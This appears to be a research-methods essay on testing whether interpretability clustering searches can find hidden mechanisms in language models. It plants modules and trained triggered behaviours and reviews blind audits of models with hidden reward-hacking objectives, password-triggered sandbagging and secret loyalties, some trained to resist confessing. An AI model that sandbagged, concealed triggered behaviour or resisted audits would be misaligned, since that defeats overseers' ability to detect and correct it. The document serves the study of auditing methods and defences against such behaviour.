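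The simplest way to plant a module is to change only the graph. Suppose neurons a and b need a link, and a is already linked to x and b to y. Replacing a–x and b–y with a–b and x–y leaves each neuron's degree unchanged. In a weighted graph, the two removed links should have similar weights. Turning six neurons into a clique takes at most 15 of these swaps, and the clique doesn't stand out by having extra links because the degrees stay the same. Planting thirty such cliques would change fewer than one in 10,000 links in the Llama-3.1-8B graph with an average degree of 50.

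A modularity search should fail this test. Each planted clique has a total degree of about 300, so a single link is enough for the search to merge it with a group of up to about 1,500 average neurons. Modularity is still worth running, because a test that every method passes is too easy to be informative.

Swapping links tests only the clustering. In a co-attribution graph, a researcher can plant the module one step earlier, in the lists of the most influential neurons for each prompt. The researcher adds the six neurons to the lists for 100 chosen prompts and removes them from 100 other lists, so each neuron appears as often as before. This also tests the rules for discarding weak links, but it assumes that the influence score would have picked the right neurons.

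Testing the whole search means training a harmless triggered behaviour into a copy of the model, such as answering in rhyme after a certain phrase, and rerunning the search from the prompts onward. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend three kinds of check on such copies. The behaviour should appear with the trigger but not on matched prompts without it. The copy should keep its general knowledge and conversational ability. Its written reasoning and its activations on ordinary text should resemble the original's.

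Many existing test models would fail. Wang and colleagues examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden decision rule, and the naturalness of their reasoning averaged only 47% of the original model's score. One remedy is to average the weights of the trained copy with those of the original:

W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_trained

Lowering q undoes some of the damage but also weakens the behaviour. A researcher could vary q to plant one behaviour at several strengths.

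Training determines the behaviour but not which neurons produce it. Since the researcher knows the trigger, they can use activation patching to estimate how many neurons are involved. If the behaviour needs 20,000 neurons, a search for small modules should return nothing. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, avoided this uncertainty by training small transformers to follow a circuit specified in advance, while preventing the other parts from affecting the output. Such models are good for debugging a search, but success on them may not carry over to ordinary models. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the same warning about test models built by translating a program directly into a transformer.

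Circuits that researchers have already found in the target model are valuable positive controls because they arose in ordinary training. The test should run them through every step of the search, since Shilov and colleagues recovered most of the known addition neurons with their influence score but far fewer after clustering. Known circuits mostly serve common behaviours, though, so they are a poor test of whether a search can find circuits for rare ones.

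### Drawing a recall curve

Before counting, the researcher has to decide what "found" means. One measure of overlap divides the number of neurons in both the plant and the returned group by the number in either. If a search returns five of six planted neurons in a group of eight, the overlap is 5/9, or 0.56. If it returns all six in a group of 128, the overlap is 0.05. A cut-off of 0.5 counts the first plant as found and the second as missed. If the plant is a trained behaviour, switching off the returned group should also stop that behaviour.

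A reviewer also has to notice the group, and could easily miss a dangerous one among the thousands that the Llama search returned. The reviewer should therefore not know which groups were planted.

The researcher can then plot recall against the size of the plants, how often the model uses them, and how much other work their neurons do. For the Llama search, the researcher can already use the published cut-offs to predict where recall should drop. The table shows on how many of the ten million prompts the model must use a plant before the plant's neurons can form their own group at γ = 32, the lowest resolution setting.

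| Other prompts on which each neuron makes the top five | Prompts that must use the plant |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| 3,500 (about average) | 36 |
| 40,000 | 410 |
| 100,000 | 1,030 |

Recall should also fall to zero for large planted modules, because the search discards groups of more than 128 neurons. Planting modules and running the search would test these predictions and show how gradual the drop is.

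Size, frequency and overlap interact, so three separate recall curves aren't enough. Four sizes, four frequencies and three degrees of overlap make 48 combinations, or 1,440 plants at 30 each. This is practical for plants in a graph, because one clustering run can test dozens of them. Each trained copy of the model needs a new graph, so most researchers could make only a few copies, which are most useful near the point where recall starts to drop. If recall there is 90% for plants in the graph but 40% for trained behaviours, the difference probably comes from the steps before clustering or from behaviours that have no compact mechanism.

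The researcher sets the frequency of a trained behaviour by mixing triggered prompts into the search. The curve should include a point with no triggered prompts, since a search for an unknown backdoor will usually lack the trigger. Recall there will probably be close to zero for any graph built from activity or influence.

### What 30 out of 30 shows

Suppose a search finds all 30 planted modules of one kind. If its true miss rate for that kind were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 9.5%. The miss rate is therefore below about 10% with 95% confidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* gives a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that if an event never occurs in n independent trials, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n. The next table gives exact limits, including for searches that miss some of the planted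 modules.

| Planted modules | None missed | One missed | Three missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 61% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% | 24% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

This limit describes how often the search would miss such a module. The chance that the model contains one, given that the search found nothing, also depends on how likely one was beforehand, so a miss rate below 10% doesn't mean that chance is below 10%.

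Finding planted modules also doesn't show that a search would find smaller or rarer ones. A search could find all thirty planted 50-neuron modules that the model uses on one prompt in 1,000, and still miss every six-neuron module that it uses on one in a million. It is reasonable to estimate recall between tested points on the curve, but not for modules smaller or rarer than any that were planted.

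The calculation also assumes independent trials. If thirty near-identical plants come from only three designs, the search may find or miss all the plants that share a design. In the worst case, the thirty plants amount to three trials, and the limit on the miss rate rises from 9.5% to 63%. Tuning the search on the same plants later used to measure its recall causes a similar problem. *AuditBench*, a collection of models with planted behaviours, reduces this risk by using only 12 of its 56 models to develop search tools.

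### False finds and unstable groups

A search can get high recall by returning a huge number of groups, so a recall figure means little without a rate of false finds. Shuffled data gives one estimate of that rate. In the Llama search, some shuffled groups still passed the ablation tests.

Another check is to run the investigation on a model with nothing planted in it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gave an automated auditor transcripts from such models and asked it to describe any hidden quirk. For an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the auditor correctly reported no quirk only 8% of the time when the prompt forbade the model to deny having goals, and about half the time under two other prompts. When it was wrong, it typically reported a vague goal of maximising user engagement. An auditor that almost always reports something will sometimes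 identify a planted behaviour by luck.

Repeated runs can expose groups that depend on chance, which are common because modularity has many near-optimal partitions. Good and colleagues estimated how many by considering a row of k communities, each joined to the next by one link. Cutting or keeping each of the k − 1 links gives 2^(k−1) ways to combine whole communities, or 8.4 million for 24 communities. Communities with more links between them can combine in even more ways, so a single modularity partition is least trustworthy for a graph with many clear modules.

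The partitions can also differ in their largest groups. Good and colleagues compared many high-scoring partitions of a bacterium's metabolic network, which has 482 nodes. When they kept only the nine largest groups in each partition and lumped the rest together, the average difference between partitions fell by 0.05%. Almost half of the difference remained when they kept only the two largest groups.

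A simple remedy is to run the algorithm 100 times with different random seeds and record how often each pair of neurons ends up in the same group. Louvain can make a result look more stable than it is. On the metabolic network, average module density varied less than half as much across Louvain runs as across runs of simulated annealing, a slower method that explores more partitions. An algorithm that always returns the same partition hides the problem completely. Good and colleagues expect other scores to have similar trouble, and say that setting γ above 1 reduces it somewhat.

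### Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

Blind audits test the investigators as well as their tools, because the auditors don't know what the planted behaviour is. In an early example from 2025, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden reward-hacking objective, according to *AuditBench*. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent given the same challenge succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings. Access to interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data was crucial. Anthropic had used this challenge to develop the agent, so both figures may be too high. A second agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, found seven of ten planted behaviours but left a human many transcripts to review.

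Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the task harder by including decoys. One team prepared five models. Some were sandbagging, meaning they hid their ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The others performed normally but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing activations. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and labelling all three normal models as sandbaggers.

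The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagger, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues reasonably say that they can't estimate a detection rate from the ten models in their practice and final games, but the false accusations alone are a good reason to include decoys in any test of a search.

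*AuditBench* is large enough to compare tools. It has 14 planted behaviours, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country, across 56 models, most of which resist confessing. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make up to ten guesses each time.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
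| Chat, plus a second model that writes many openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The way a behaviour had been planted affected success about as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods to 22.2% for the hardest. On the easiest models, tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the models with the strongest training against confession, they tended to lower it slightly.

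In some audits, the agent had the right evidence from its tools but failed to use it. For example, one model hardcoded answers to programming tests, and a sparse autoencoder showed active features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent asked only general coding questions and missed the behaviour. A reviewer could also overlook evidence in a list of neuron groups, so this is another reason to count a plant as found only when the reviewer flags it. None of these audits tested a clustering search, so their success rates can't be used as estimates of its recall.

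### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

The main objection to testing with planted behaviours is that they may be unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* showed that training on a narrow subject can shift a model's activations even on unrelated text. In a co-attribution graph, such a shift could make the planted neurons influential on ordinary prompts and link them together, whereas a natural mechanism of the same size might be active only after its trigger.

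Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects how easily a planted quirk can be found. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whatever the method. They then looked for the quirks with activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. On average, the oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in clean models trained on those models' answers. Blending the quirk into a model's original training data also made it harder to find in most cases. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons, the quirk became harder to find in two,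 easier in two, and stayed about the same in four.

Natural behaviours may be harder still. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours from models' responses to real users and tested their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function because the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". An AI agent then had to predict which edits would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations had all helped in audits of planted behaviours, but here they gave no improvement over reading the transcript.

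Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, while a natural behaviour usually depends on something already in the prompt. The experiment is strong evidence against assuming that success on planted quirks will transfer to natural behaviours. It is weaker evidence about clustering followed by ablation, because it did not let the agent change the model's activations.

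Plants can also be harder to find than natural behaviours. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained their sandbaggers directly in how to underperform, whereas a model that decides to sandbag through its own reasoning might reveal this in what it writes. Poor training can also make a plant harder to read. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, a tool that translates activations into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

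The best response is to plant each behaviour in several ways and report the recall for each method, including the worst. Szablewski and colleagues recommend including models trained on another planted model's answers, which are hard test cases and take relatively little compute to make. Known circuits are also useful because they test the search on mechanisms that nobody planted. If planted mechanisms are easier to find than natural ones, a search that misses them will do even worse on natural ones, so failing the test is more informative than passing it. When a search finds every planted mechanism, readers still have to judge how far that result extends to natural ones.

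### What a report of a clustering search should state

- The exact model, and whether it is the base version or has had chat or safety training.
- What the nodes and links represent, the sources and number of prompts, the token positions covered, and every cut-off for discarding links.
- The number of nodes and links, the clustering score and algorithm, every value of γ, and any limit on group size.
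- How many groups the search returned, how many someone tested by ablation, and what counted as passing.
- How many modules the researchers planted at each level, how many separate designs these came from, and which ones they used to tune the search.
- The definition of "found", and whether the reviewer knew which groups were plants.
- Recall for each combination of size, frequency and overlap, with the upper limit on the miss rate and a description of every miss.
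- The results of the same search on shuffled data and on a model with nothing planted in it.
- How often each reported group reappeared across random seeds and fresh samples of prompts.
- The sizes, frequencies and kinds of behaviour that no plant covered.
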